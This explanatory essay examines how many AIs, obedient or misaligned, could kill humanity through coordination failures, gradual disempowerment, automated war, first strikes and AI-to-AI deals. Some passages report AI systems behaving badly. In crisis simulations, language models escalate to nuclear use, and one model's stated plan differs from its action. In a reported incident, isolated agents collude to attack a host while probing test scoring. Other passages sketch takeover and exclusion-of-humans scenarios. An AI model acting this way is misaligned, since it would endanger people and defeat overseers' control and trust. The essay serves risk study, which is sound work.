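A shared atmosphere better explains how obedient AIs could kill their owners. Suppose ten owners of equal size can each build a new factory complex that heats the planet. Each complex earns its owner 3 units of profit and does 10 units of damage, shared equally by all ten. An owner who builds one gains 3 and loses 1 from it, so each owner does better by building, whatever the others do. But if all ten build, each gains 3 and loses 10, a net loss of 7. They would all prefer that nobody built, and honest AI advisers would tell them so. The advisers would also have to tell each owner that holding back alone would increase that owner's loss from 7 to 9.

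If there were only two or three owners, each would suffer at least a third of the damage from a new complex, which is more than the profit, so each would hold back without any agreement. With four owners, each would suffer only 2.5 units and would build. A sole ruler would suffer all the damage and would have the strongest reason to stop. This is an advantage of having one power when the AIs are obedient, and it doesn't require the ruler to be kind.

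Ten owners could still save themselves by agreeing to fine anyone who built a complex. Any fine above 2 units would work, but someone would need the power to collect it. Kosoy thought obedient AIs might help solve this problem, because their owners could ask them to design AIs that cooperate better. Even uncooperative AIs would have a reason to make themselves cooperative if they thought others might do the same.

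An owner has nothing to gain by building another complex if it would certainly kill everyone, including the owner. The danger is greater if each complex adds so little harm that nobody can identify the fatal one, or if the owners expect to survive in sealed shelters. With shelters, most people might die while the owners survived, which would be a catastrophe but not extinction unless the shelters later failed.

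The earlier estimate of waste heat gives a rough idea of how much time people would have to react. Industry that used 2,500 terawatts would warm the Earth by a little over one degree. Three doublings later, at 20,000 terawatts, the warming would reach ten degrees. If industry doubled every year, it would go from the first level to the second in only three years, although the oceans would delay some of the warming. But people can calculate this warming today, ten doublings before industry would reach 20,000 terawatts. People with capable and honest advisers would be unlikely to miss the danger, so extinction through waste heat would require a failure to agree on how to prevent it.

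### Whether governments would step in

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, thought such an agreement was feasible. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined economy of more than $40 trillion at the time, and China had one of more than $14 trillion, together about two-fifths of the world economy. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. If their AIs were honest, advisers would warn the leaders that unregulated competition would kill them and everyone else. Only a few governments would have to agree, and they could give up a lot of growth and still stay ahead of smaller rivals.

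Shulman thought the great powers might knowingly take enormous risks, but probably wouldn't. He also saw trouble if small firms or countries could match the superpowers before the superpowers stopped them. But he thought that even reasonably good alignment between each AI and its owner would remove most of the risk in Critch's stories. He worried about competition mainly because it could lead people to give power to AIs that were not well aligned.

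Critch was less confident that governments would notice in time. In his example of the two cultures, each step is too small to make the leaders negotiate, and by the time the danger is obvious, they have lost much of their power. Shulman expected leaders to treat the problem like nuclear war, which threatens them personally, rather than like climate change, where each country is tempted to leave the work to others. But a slow loss of farmland might look more like climate change for a long time, until the leaders believed that they would die of it.

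*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* gives a reason to doubt that good advisers are enough. It compares people to monkeys in a valuable forest beside a city where humans make all the important decisions. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who argue earnestly for them, but other humans and organizations pursue their own growth and security. The forest is still in danger, even though the representatives can see what is happening. The comparison is weaker if every AI obeys some person, because then every human in the city would answer to a monkey. It fits better if companies and governments have AIs that serve the institution rather than anyone in it.

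### Gradual disempowerment

Shulman's argument assumes that governments want people, or at least their own leaders, to survive. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions have served people fairly well mostly because they needed people. Wages make up about 60 percent of the US economy and consumer spending about 70 percent, so companies mainly pay people to make things that people want. States need taxpayers and soldiers. Cultures that destroyed their own followers tended to disappear with them. Once AIs do the work, all these restraints weaken, even if no AI tries to seize power and each does what its operator asks.

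Losses in one area also lead to losses in others. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can lobby for laws that let it replace more of them. If the state taxes the company and pays people an income, they depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

Most of the scenario concerns human influence rather than survival. Kulveit and colleagues call it "relative" disempowerment when people stay prosperous but control a shrinking part of the economy. They might still hold elections while politicians rely on AIs to write and explain the laws. In "absolute" disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs in a rich economy, and a few of the mechanisms that could cause this might also cause extinction. AIs could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Companies could stop maintaining the farms and supply chains that keep people alive, because human customers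 had become such a small part of the market. An ideology that favored human extinction could also spread more easily, since it could now persist without living humans.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes", because it would be global and permanent and because people need substantial resources. The last point is true on Earth, where farming takes up more than a third of the land, but less true of an economy that could grow food in greenhouses or expand into space. People with no property would lose access to food first, while the owners of AI companies could still buy it, so competition for resources could kill billions of people long before it threatened the last few thousand.

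In later work that Kulveit and colleagues cite, Critch argues more directly that human extinction is highly probable. He expects people to gradually automate a set of industries that can sustain a non-human economy. Pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or a combination would then kill the last humans. The most important condition in this account is that the machines' economy can run without people, because until then a famine among the workers would also stop the factories.

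### Who would still be in charge

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed critique of the paper, accepts that most people could lose their influence but disputes that everyone would. When wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human and could have their AIs invest for them. Even if AIs earned wages, they might not accumulate wealth, because people could copy them so cheaply that their pay would fall to the cost of running them. The likely result is a great concentration of power among a few people.

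The critique's author also asks how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies could lose control if their AIs were truthful. Only a few dozen people would have to cooperate, and repeated dealings would make this easier because anyone who cheated could expect retaliation later. At worst, they could wait in bunkers while their AIs competed on the surface. The author guesses that disempowerment of all humans despite technical alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The author asks for concrete examples of strong incentives to do things that harm people, such as ending food production, and finds few convincing ones.

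Kulveit replied in the comments that few people really control states and large corporations in this way. The person nominally in charge often serves the institution, and its AIs will probably serve it too. He gave the example of Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its predecessors collected customs duties in the thirteenth century, when the king had a lot of say over the money. It still collects taxes in the king's name, but he no longer decides what happens to the money. Another commenter objected that kings hadn't lost their power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded, James II was overthrown, and the American colonies won independence in a war. If leaders lost power to AIs the same way, it would look more like a violent takeover than a gradual drift.

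Kulveit's point matters for extinction because a ministry, like a company, could outlast every living person. If nobody can change the instructions of the AIs that serve such institutions, the world might appear to have rival human principals but be closer to one in which the AIs serve no human. The critic asks why people in office would let this happen while they could still change the AI's goals. One reply in the paper's defense was that people often accept bargains that favor the short term. A leader might choose to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and let an AI take over afterwards, and every such choice would put pressure on others to do the same.

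The two sides also disagreed about how well property would protect people. Someone on the paper's side pointed out in reply that people who lose their savings but can still work don't starve, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension might. To protect its owners, property also has to keep up with the economy's growth. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Christiano's example assumes that every owner earns the same return. If the owner who saved 95 percent earned a return one-fifth below average, that owner's share would fall to about 12 percent of its original size instead of 69 percent. AI advisers might prevent bad investments, as predicted in the critique, but they couldn't help people who owned nothing to begin with.

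In the critique, the author tries to construct a stronger version of the scenario, which starts with about 20 leading AI companies and several competing blocs. Their AIs don't seek power but serve people imperfectly, and companies stop offering truthful ones because the truth makes them look bad. People come to believe it is fine for AIs to replace humanity, a view known as successionism. The author finds it harder to believe that everyone would die in this world, because people would see it coming and try to coordinate. Everyone might still die after decades of cultural change, if countries came to think their AIs were superior to people and worth racing to preserve, or if people refused to believe the warnings.

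One commenter suggested shorter routes to extinction. Keeping humanity alive would cost a wealthy ruler very little, but the ruler might prefer to spend the money on something else, such as a simulation of humanity's finest moments. A government might also force everyone to become software in order to save resources. No human body would survive that, even though the AIs had obeyed their owners. The critic replied that keeping everyone now alive would be extremely cheap as long as people limited how many children they had.

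### Later models and criticism

Later studies have developed parts of the argument, mostly those about influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in how people already use AI models. It counts deference to an AI as disempowerment only if it leaves people with, for example, a distorted picture of reality or value judgments that aren't really their own. The study predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AIs before they compete with AIs acting alone. It describes gradual disempowerment as more permanent and pervasive than this everyday kind, so even strong evidence of the everyday kind would be little help in predicting whether anyone will die.

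*Position* (2026), which argues for a "token tax" on AI, compares future governments to states that live on oil revenue and have little incentive to look after their citizens. It urges governments to pass the tax while they still have an incentive to do so. The tax could keep people fed, but it would create the dependence on the state that Kulveit and colleagues warn about.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) comes closer to addressing survival. Its flowchart leads from capable AI to widespread use, then to the loss of paid work, and finally to people being unable to afford what they need to live. It doesn't explain why governments would let people starve, or why the owners would die as well.

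A more formal treatment, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), distinguishes the two outcomes. It rates human influence on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means people have no meaningful agency. A low score describes only the present. Disempowerment is permanent if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. Permanently disempowered people may still be numerous and prosperous. By this definition, a country that delegates nearly all its decisions to AIs but can still replace them has not been permanently disempowered.

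Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes gradual scenarios for including only the feedback that makes matters worse. People's expectations can change what happens, as when depositors ruin a sound bank because they think it will fail. If people expected AIs to make them powerless, they might organize against automation long before it was complete. That could stop the production web while it still needed human workers. But if only some countries held back, the others might overtake them, as Kulveit and colleagues point out. Jedlička also thinks the spread of AI could bring major social conflict, which the gradual scenarios largely leave out.

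## Many AIs serving rival humans: war and first strikes

Obedient AIs could also kill everyone by fighting for their owners. An obedient AI will plan attacks, aim weapons and mislead the enemy if the government that owns it orders it to. The AIs have no reason of their own to fight, so the danger depends on why their owners fight and how having such AIs changes those reasons.

### Why rational rivals go to war

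War destroys things both sides want, so two rational sides should usually do better by settling without fighting. Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 100 units, A would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 10 units. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 units from war, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 units leaves both sides better off than fighting.

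The political scientist James Fearon asked in a 1995 article, "Rationalist explanations for war", why states sometimes fail to reach such a bargain. Each side may have private information about its own forces and a motive to exaggerate its strength. If A thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning and B thinks its own chance is 60 percent, A will hold out for at least 70 units and B for at least 50, but there are only 100 to share.

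States may also be unable to trust each other's promises, especially when power is shifting. Suppose B is growing stronger and will have a 90 percent chance of winning a war next year. A can fight now and expect 50 units, or wait and get 20 at most. B would promise A 60 units forever in return for peace, but next year B would gain by breaking that promise, and no higher authority could stop it. So A attacks now, although both sides would have preferred the deal.

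In each of these wars, the attacker hopes to win something and survive to enjoy it. No sane leader would deliberately start a war they knew would kill everyone. A war that leaves no survivors would therefore probably begin by mistake, through a threat that went wrong, or because the attacker wrongly expected to survive.

### What AI advisers change

Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung discuss these causes of war in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They think AI could reduce miscalculation by providing better information, helping to monitor arms control agreements and avoiding some of the emotional errors people make. But it could make the balance of power harder to judge. Spies can't count AI the way they count planes and missiles, and tests of AI capabilities are imprecise. A secret cyberattack might leave a country much weaker than it believes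 when it enters a crisis. Obedient AIs don't solve this problem, because they will help a principal who wants to bluff.

AI might also let countries make commitments they can't break. If B could build an AI that enforced its promise to A, and A could verify this, A would no longer need to attack. But Rendall and colleagues note that binding commitments would also be useful for coercion. B could install an AI that couldn't be switched off and would destroy A if A refused a demand. A would then have to give in, unless it had already installed an AI that would respond to any such threat with war. If each side made its commitment before learning of the other's, they could end up in a war that neither wanted.

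AI seems most likely to make shifts in power more dangerous. If AIs could rapidly improve themselves, one country might pull far ahead within months. Some analysts fear that it could then find its rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defense, and attack without fear of retaliation. Fearon doubts this because he thinks countermeasures could defeat even methods devised by a superintelligence. Others expect spies to copy any breakthrough before it makes much difference. But as Rendall and colleagues point out, even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make leaders quick to fire.

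It is unclear whether a country would go to war to stop a rival's AI program. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and war would be dangerous because the two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. But leaders might accept that risk if they could see that the other side's AIs were rapidly improving themselves. The two countries might fight over Taiwan anyway, and much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from there.

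War is the second of the paper's three risks. The others are losing the race and losing control of the AI, which the authors consider potentially much worse. They doubt that China is currently racing toward superintelligence and advise the United States not to provoke it into doing so. They also recommend sharing safety research, as the United States did when it told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

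### Flash war

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch describes a "flash war". Countries A and B each develop AI that monitors the weapons of foreign powers. To deter each other, both set their systems to respond to any apparent attack by annihilating the enemy and its allies. A's system then malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone.

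In a second version, teams of people monitor the detection systems, with public instructions to retaliate in the same way. A malfunction misinforms one team, and everyone dies, as in the first version. Critch argues that replacing the machine with a person changes little if the person follows the same rule. More reliable detectors would help, but he thinks the practice of answering huge threats with huge threats is also to blame.

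A person might disobey an order to retaliate, though. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. An AI might do the same if its principal had told it to use its judgment, and it might be better at spotting false alarms. But an AI that strictly followed the order would be more dangerous than a person who hesitated.

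Governments might want an AI that doesn't hesitate, because a threat works better if the enemy believes it. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026) mentions experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automation can make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control. Several governments have promised that humans will stay in charge of nuclear launches. But Rendall and colleagues doubt that all nuclear powers would keep this promise, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating such decisions. A weak country that feared losing its weapons in a first strike would have the strongest motive to automate.

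Critch thinks a slow war would give people more chances to make peace, but he can imagine one that ends in extinction. Each side reluctantly builds ever more lethal robots to hunt enemy citizens and leaders, until nobody is left on either side. This requires both governments to keep preferring war to surrender while their own populations die out.

### Whether a capable AI would see the disaster coming

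Jesse Clifton, who studies conflict between AI systems, proposed another version of the flash war in the comments under Critch's post. Leaders hand most military decisions to AIs, wrongly believing that the AIs are extremely good at making them. The AIs mean well but adopt hair-trigger commitments to retaliate. They tell their leaders about these commitments and sincerely persuade them that this is the best strategy. Something then sets off the commitments, and the war moves too fast for people to intervene. The AIs fight on until humanity is extinct or civilization has collapsed beyond recovery, with everyone involved believing at every step that they are doing what is best for their own side.

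Shulman, who had also argued that honest AIs would warn governments about the production web, found it hard to believe that leaders would hand over so much to such incompetent systems, with no way to take it back. If AIs were advanced enough to launch nuclear weapons without human direction, he expected them to be reasonably good at forecasting the consequences. He accepted that failed bargaining could end in mutual destruction, but he thought it shouldn't usually come as a surprise, because the AIs would have told their leaders how likely it was.

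Clifton was less sure. Leaders might see an AI outperform people in many fields and wrongly conclude that it would also manage a nuclear crisis well. Competition could tempt them to deploy it before anyone had tested it properly, and governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. Leaders might also refuse to take back control once a war had started, even if they could, because they thought the AI would fight better than they would.

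If Shulman is right about forecasting, his argument rules out nasty surprises but not risks that leaders take knowingly. An AI might accurately warn that standing firm in a crisis carries a 2 percent chance of killing everyone, and a leader might stand firm anyway. Fifty such decisions would leave humanity with a 36 percent chance of survival (0.98^50). Another participant in the discussion found the number of nuclear near misses reassuring, because it suggests that something has repeatedly kept countries from nuclear war. Part of the reason may have been people like Petrov, who would have no role in a fully automated system.

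### Why it might pay to attack first

Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) argues that obedient AIs become more dangerous as more people have them. He expects the first human-level AIs to follow orders, because the people in charge of building them will want to keep control. Stopping everyone else from building one would be hard and might start a nuclear war, so the first owners may not try. More and more people would then own AIs that can improve themselves. Herd writes that sooner or later someone will tell an AI to hide, improve itself and take over. It could build robot factories underground, or far from Earth if necessary, and invent weapons until it had one that would work.

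He compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Suppose lasting peace is worth 8 to each of two owners, a successful surprise attack is worth 10 to the attacker and 0 to the victim, and a war in which both attack is worth 1 to each. An owner who attacks gets 10 instead of 8 if the other stays peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if the other attacks too. So both attack, and each gets 1 instead of 8. When people play such games repeatedly, they can punish a betrayal in the next round, but the victim of a successful first strike has no next round in which to do so.

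Most owners might not want to rule the world, and Herd grants that many would prefer the much greater wealth available through cooperation. Suppose peace is worth 8 to each owner and a successful surprise attack only 6, so everyone prefers peace to victory. An owner with one rival should then stay peaceful if the chance that the rival does the same is more than one in three. (With a probability p of peace, staying peaceful is worth 8p and attacking is worth 6p + (1 − p), which are equal at p = 1/3.) Trusting one rival that much should be easy. But with 99 rivals, if each independently has a 98 percent chance of staying peaceful, the chance that they all do is only about 14 percent, so the same owner would do better to attack, purely out of fear.

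Herd thinks the result could be extinction or a permanent dystopia. But in his scenario the attacker plans to survive and may have to "reboot a new civilization" with whatever is left. If the plan works, one human rules through an obedient AI, and humanity survives as long as that person wants it to and enough people are left. Everyone dies only if the attack does more damage than the attacker intended, or the victims' AIs retaliate and kill the attacker too.

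After discussing the argument with readers, Herd concluded that humanity could survive with a handful of superintelligent AIs belonging to a few governments, "but not indefinitely" unless the AIs found new ways to cooperate. He considers this situation fairly similar to the nuclear standoff, which has lasted so far with nine countries. He also came to think that the first groups to control such AIs would probably try to stop others from getting them, even at some risk, because the danger would be so obvious. His main hope is that they would declare a worldwide moratorium, enforce it with as little violence as possible, and share the benefits widely enough to win other governments over.

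### A hundred AIs watching each other

One of Herd's readers suggested that a world with a hundred obedient AIs might be stable. Most governments would have one, and so would some companies and rich individuals. Any single AI might be able to destroy everything, but the other 99 would oppose it, and together they would stop anyone from building an AI that wanted to destroy everything. The AIs would also know so much about each other that they could usually predict who would win a war, so the weaker side would give way without fighting. Ideally, none would have more than a fifth of the total power.

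Herd replied that he wished this were true but doubted that such a world would last more than a few years. Blowing things up seemed to him much easier than building things that can't be blown up. Deterrence also requires knowing who attacked, and an owner who could disguise an attack might trick two rivals into destroying each other. He said groups might escape this danger by scattering into space, where distance would make attacks harder and retaliation agreements might work.

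Another reader thought the AIs would arrange a merger, because war wastes resources and some bargain is always better than fighting. Herd answered that someone who expects to win almost everything by striking first has little reason to bargain. It is also hard to know whether a party to the merger will keep the agreement after its AI has changed itself. This is Fearon's commitment problem again, and its severity depends partly on whether people can learn to verify what an AI will do.

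Mutual policing should work best against attacks that take time and leave traces. If someone needs two years to build an underground factory, 99 rivals have two years to notice the missing materials and the heat. They would have much less chance of stopping an attack that takes an hour. And if defense is generally harder than attack, AIs can kill everyone just by trying to follow orders. Suppose each of two leaders orders an AI to destroy the enemy and protect the leader's own citizens. Each AI may carry out the first order and fail at the second, leaving nobody alive on either side.

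### Deterrence by sabotage

Another proposal is to stop a dangerous AI before anyone finishes building it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which countries sabotage any rival's bid for complete dominance through AI. They have to worry whether the bid succeeds or fails, because either a dominant rival or an AI that nobody controls could threaten their survival. Each country expects its rivals to sabotage such a bid, so none attempts one.

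The rivals would start with espionage and could then quietly corrupt a training run or make chips fail more often. If that didn't work, they could openly attack the data center's cooling or power supply, then bomb it, and finally threaten other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues think countries are already in this position, because sabotage is relatively easy and nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. Burying one would make construction take three to five times as long and still leave it open to hackers and disloyal staff.

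They expect that keeping the standoff stable will take effort. They say each country should make clear in advance what it would do and when, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a larger war. Countries should also build large data centers far from cities, and AIs could inspect facilities and report whether they follow the rules without revealing the facilities' secrets. The standoff is meant to last only until countries agree on safer ways to develop AI, not for decades.

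MAIM has an important advantage over the deterrence in Critch's story because its first steps destroy computers instead of people. A country attacked because of a false alarm might lose a data center but not its population. But the last steps could still lead to nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and they struggle to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They also expect better algorithms to make it possible, in the long run, to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Saboteurs would then have no single data center to attack, and the number of owners could rise toward Herd's hundred.

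### How the risk grows with the number of rivals

Suppose each of n principals has a 0.1 percent chance per year of starting an attack that ends civilization. If these chances are independent and nobody can stop an attack, the probability of getting through 50 years without one is

0.999^(50n).

This is about 90 percent for two principals, 61 percent for ten and 0.7 percent for a hundred. Fifty times as many principals could start a war when there are a hundred as when there are two, even though each is no more reckless.

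Nobody has measured the 0.1 percent figure, but nuclear history provides a weak check. Countries have possessed nuclear weapons for a combined total of about 500 years without a civilization-ending attack. If the yearly risk per country had been 1 percent, the chance of avoiding such an attack would have been less than 1 percent, so the true risk was probably lower. But that chance would have been 61 percent at a yearly risk of 0.1 percent and 95 percent at 0.01 percent, so we can't learn much from the record about which is closer. We also wouldn't be here to study the record if things had gone badly enough, and AI could change the risk in either direction.

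The results also depend heavily on how often defenses stop an attack. The table compares three assumptions: every attack succeeds, a defense stops nine attacks out of ten, or each of the attacker's rivals independently has a 5 percent chance of stopping the attack.

| Principals | No attack fails | Defense stops nine in ten | Each rival has a 5 percent chance of stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 99% | 91% |
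| 10 | 61% | 95% | 73% |
| 20 | 37% | 90% | 69% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 61% | 97% |

The last column shows how both Herd and his reader could be right. Each added rival brings more danger than protection until there are about 20, after which the risk falls, and a hundred rivals are safer than two. This depends on the rivals' chances being independent. If they all rely on the same detection software and an attacker knows how to fool it, a hundred rivals are little better than one.

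The risk of attack also depends on whether attacks are independent. If attacks happened only in worldwide crises involving everyone, and such a crisis had a 0.1 percent chance of occurring each year, the chance of avoiding an attack for 50 years would be 95 percent for any number of principals. But if each pair of principals has its own quarrels and fears, the risk grows with the number of pairs. Ten principals form 45 pairs, and with a yearly risk of 0.2 percent per pair, they have only about a 1 percent chance of avoiding an attack for 50 years.

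We should also allow for uncertainty about the risk per principal. Suppose this risk is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 0.001 percent a year, and is the same for every principal. With a hundred principals and no defense, the chance of getting through 50 years is 0.7 percent in the first case and 95 percent in the second, or about 48 percent on average. Using the average risk in the formula would give 8 percent, which is far too pessimistic.

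The risk could also fall over time. If better monitoring halved it every ten years, a hundred principals with no other defense would have a 14 percent chance of getting through 50 years, instead of 0.7 percent. A more ambitious goal would be to make each principal much safer from the start. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what risk of igniting the atmosphere would be acceptable, and Compton answered three in a million. If each of a hundred principals kept its yearly risk that low, they would have a 98.5 percent chance of getting through the same period.

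### Language models in simulated crises

Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its own move, and then secretly chose what it would actually do. Its options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent couldn't tell that it was an accident.

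At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent escalated to threats of strategic nuclear strikes. No model used any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule escalated its already extreme choices. In one of those cases, GPT-5.2 had described its planned strikes as "strictly limited". These accidental escalations resemble Critch's flash war, in which an accident is so deadly because both sides are already close to war.

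GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a scenario had a deadline. In open-ended games against other models, it usually avoided using nuclear weapons and lost every time. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won three-quarters of the time. On Payne's scale, where all-out nuclear war is 1,000, its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900. A government that tested such a model only in open-ended crises could badly misjudge what it would do under a deadline.

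The games also bear on the disagreement between Shulman and Clifton. The models often predicted their opponents well but sometimes failed at the most important moments. Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but still predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back, and lost. This is some evidence for Clifton's worry that leaders could trust a system that usually forecasts well but fails in a crisis. It is weaker evidence about the far more capable AIs Shulman had in mind, and companies have already released models stronger than these three.

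Earlier tests produced similar results. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes an experiment in which five models each controlled eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. The scenarios began with an invasion, a cyberattack or neither, and the nations chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to starting a war. Conflict escalated at first in every scenario, and no model brought it back down. Payne also describes a study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in which models responded more aggressively than national security experts to a crisis between the United States and China, and were very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

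That sensitivity makes it hard to know what the tests measure. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gives nine models the same history of nine rounds of conflict over a fictional resource and asks for one decision, changing only the language of the prompt. Several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine answer when the same decision is presented as a move in an academic game. The player making the decision is the only one with nuclear weapons, so launching them carries no risk of retaliation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control.

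Payne's games have similar limits. There were only 21, and the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario. Every game also produced a winner, while a real nuclear war might not. A model that has learned to play games may treat such a contest as something to win, and might advise a real president quite differently. The results make it unwise to assume that AIs will be peaceful by default, but we can't use the 95 percent figure to estimate how often real crises would turn nuclear.

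### War that leaves no survivors

A war could kill billions of people without causing extinction. If it killed 99.9 percent of humanity, about eight million people would still be alive. They might later die from hunger, disease or further fighting, but they might also recover. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, treats catastrophe and extinction as points on a spectrum and notes that catastrophe can lead to extinction. He says it is debated whether a full nuclear exchange could destroy humanity, but he finds it at least plausible that immediate deaths, a nuclear winter and the collapse of infrastructure could together threaten extinction.

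Critch doesn't explain how his flash war kills people in countries that took no part in it. A nuclear war between two countries and their allies would expose other countries to smoke, cold and the loss of trade. Some of those countries grow their own food and are far from the likely targets. For everyone to die, the effects would have to reach every country and outlast its supplies.

Weapons that spread by themselves or search for people would be more likely to kill everyone. Nielsen discusses an engineered virus that combines the worst features of several known ones, and mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of normal biological molecules and might escape the immune defenses of many species. AI could make both easier to develop. A government might hesitate to release a weapon that would also kill its own people, but it might wrongly trust its vaccine, or threaten to release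 the weapon if attacked. Robots like those in Critch's slow war could hunt survivors in remote places, and if everyone with the authority to stop them were dead, obedient robots might continue.

The numbers above count attacks that end civilization, which some people might survive. If there were no defense, one in ten such attacks left no survivors, and no further attacks followed the first, the risk of extinction over 50 years would be about 1 percent with two principals and 10 percent with a hundred. Nielsen thinks a world with fewer than ten nuclear powers can perhaps avoid using the weapons, but a world with thousands of rogue nuclear actors could not. If he is right, the number of people who control such weapons affects the chance of a terrible war, but whether anyone survives it depends largely on the kind of weapon.

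## Many AIs that serve no human

Rival human owners at least want to stay alive. If every AI is misaligned, none of them serves a human it would need to keep alive, and any of them might kill everyone for the same reasons a single misaligned AI might. But several AIs also have to deal with each other. If they can divide the world among themselves without us, they are as dangerous as one. If their agreements also have to protect people, we are safer with several. If they can't agree at all, their competition might kill us even if each AI alone would have spared us.

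### How several AIs could act as one

AIs that coexist might need something like the rule of law, and people might benefit from it too. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that there may not be several AIs for long. One might overpower the rest. AIs with similar abilities might jointly build a successor with a combination of their goals, or fuse their minds.

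Like the two states that dispute a territory, AIs would usually do better by settling than by fighting. Suppose an AI that wants paperclips has a 60 percent chance of winning a war against one that wants staples. They could avoid the war by together building a successor AI that spends 60 percent of all resources on paperclips and 40 percent on staples. People would get nothing from this deal, because neither AI wants anything for them.

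The obstacles that stop states from reaching a bargain could also stop AIs. Each might exaggerate its strength and distrust the other's promises. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs could solve both problems by inspecting each other's minds, or by redesigning themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy. They could also build a successor together, each watching the other's work. Humans couldn't join such a deal, because we couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat us.

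Guive Assadi, who works at a company that sells training environments to AI developers, is less convinced. In *The case for AI property rights* (2026), he expects AIs to coordinate better than people do, but not perfectly. He points out that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so letting another AI look inside may not prove much. If AIs built a new AI jointly, one side could hide a back door that a less skilled side might not find.

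AIs wouldn't need perfect coordination to leave people out, though. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European governments that distrusted each other agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no African ruler took part. Rivalry between colonial powers did sometimes help the people they wanted to rule. Ethiopia bought guns from competing European countries and defeated an Italian invasion in 1896, but it had something to pay with and soldiers who could use the guns. The colonizers also wanted workers and taxpayers, so they usually had a reason to keep most of the population alive that AIs with robots wouldn't have.

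A deal among AIs could still protect people if one of the parties cared about us a little. The others would give up almost nothing by agreeing to spare us. Suppose each misaligned AI has a 10 percent chance of caring enough to ask for this. If these chances are independent, a group of ten has a 65 percent chance of including at least one that does. But a larger group is also more likely to include an AI that wants people dead. And if all the AIs had the same training, they may all care or all not care, in which case the chance that any of the ten would ask is still only 10 percent.

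An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence that AI agents can cooperate even when their developer intends to keep them apart. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) attributes an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to a swarm of OpenAI's own agents, which were taking part in a test of hacking ability. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages and files, and that hundreds of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test's scoring worked.

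The incident suggests that copies of one model may not stay separate even when a developer tries to isolate them, which is a concern for any company that plans to use some copies to guard against others. It is much weaker evidence about AIs with different goals. These agents came from one company and were in the same evaluation, so they could probably help each other without giving up anything they wanted. The paperclip and staple AIs would have to agree on who gets what, and then trust each other to keep the agreement. A more informative experiment would give agents from different companies conflicting goals and test whether they still cooperated when it meant giving up something they wanted.

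### Why AIs might respect human property

In a 2009 piece called "Prefer Law to Values", the economist Robin Hanson argued that we should care more about whether robots obey the law than whether they share our values. He compared our position, once robots can do everything better than we can, to that of someone choosing a country to retire to. Retirees need the locals to respect their savings, but don't need the locals to find them useful or love them.

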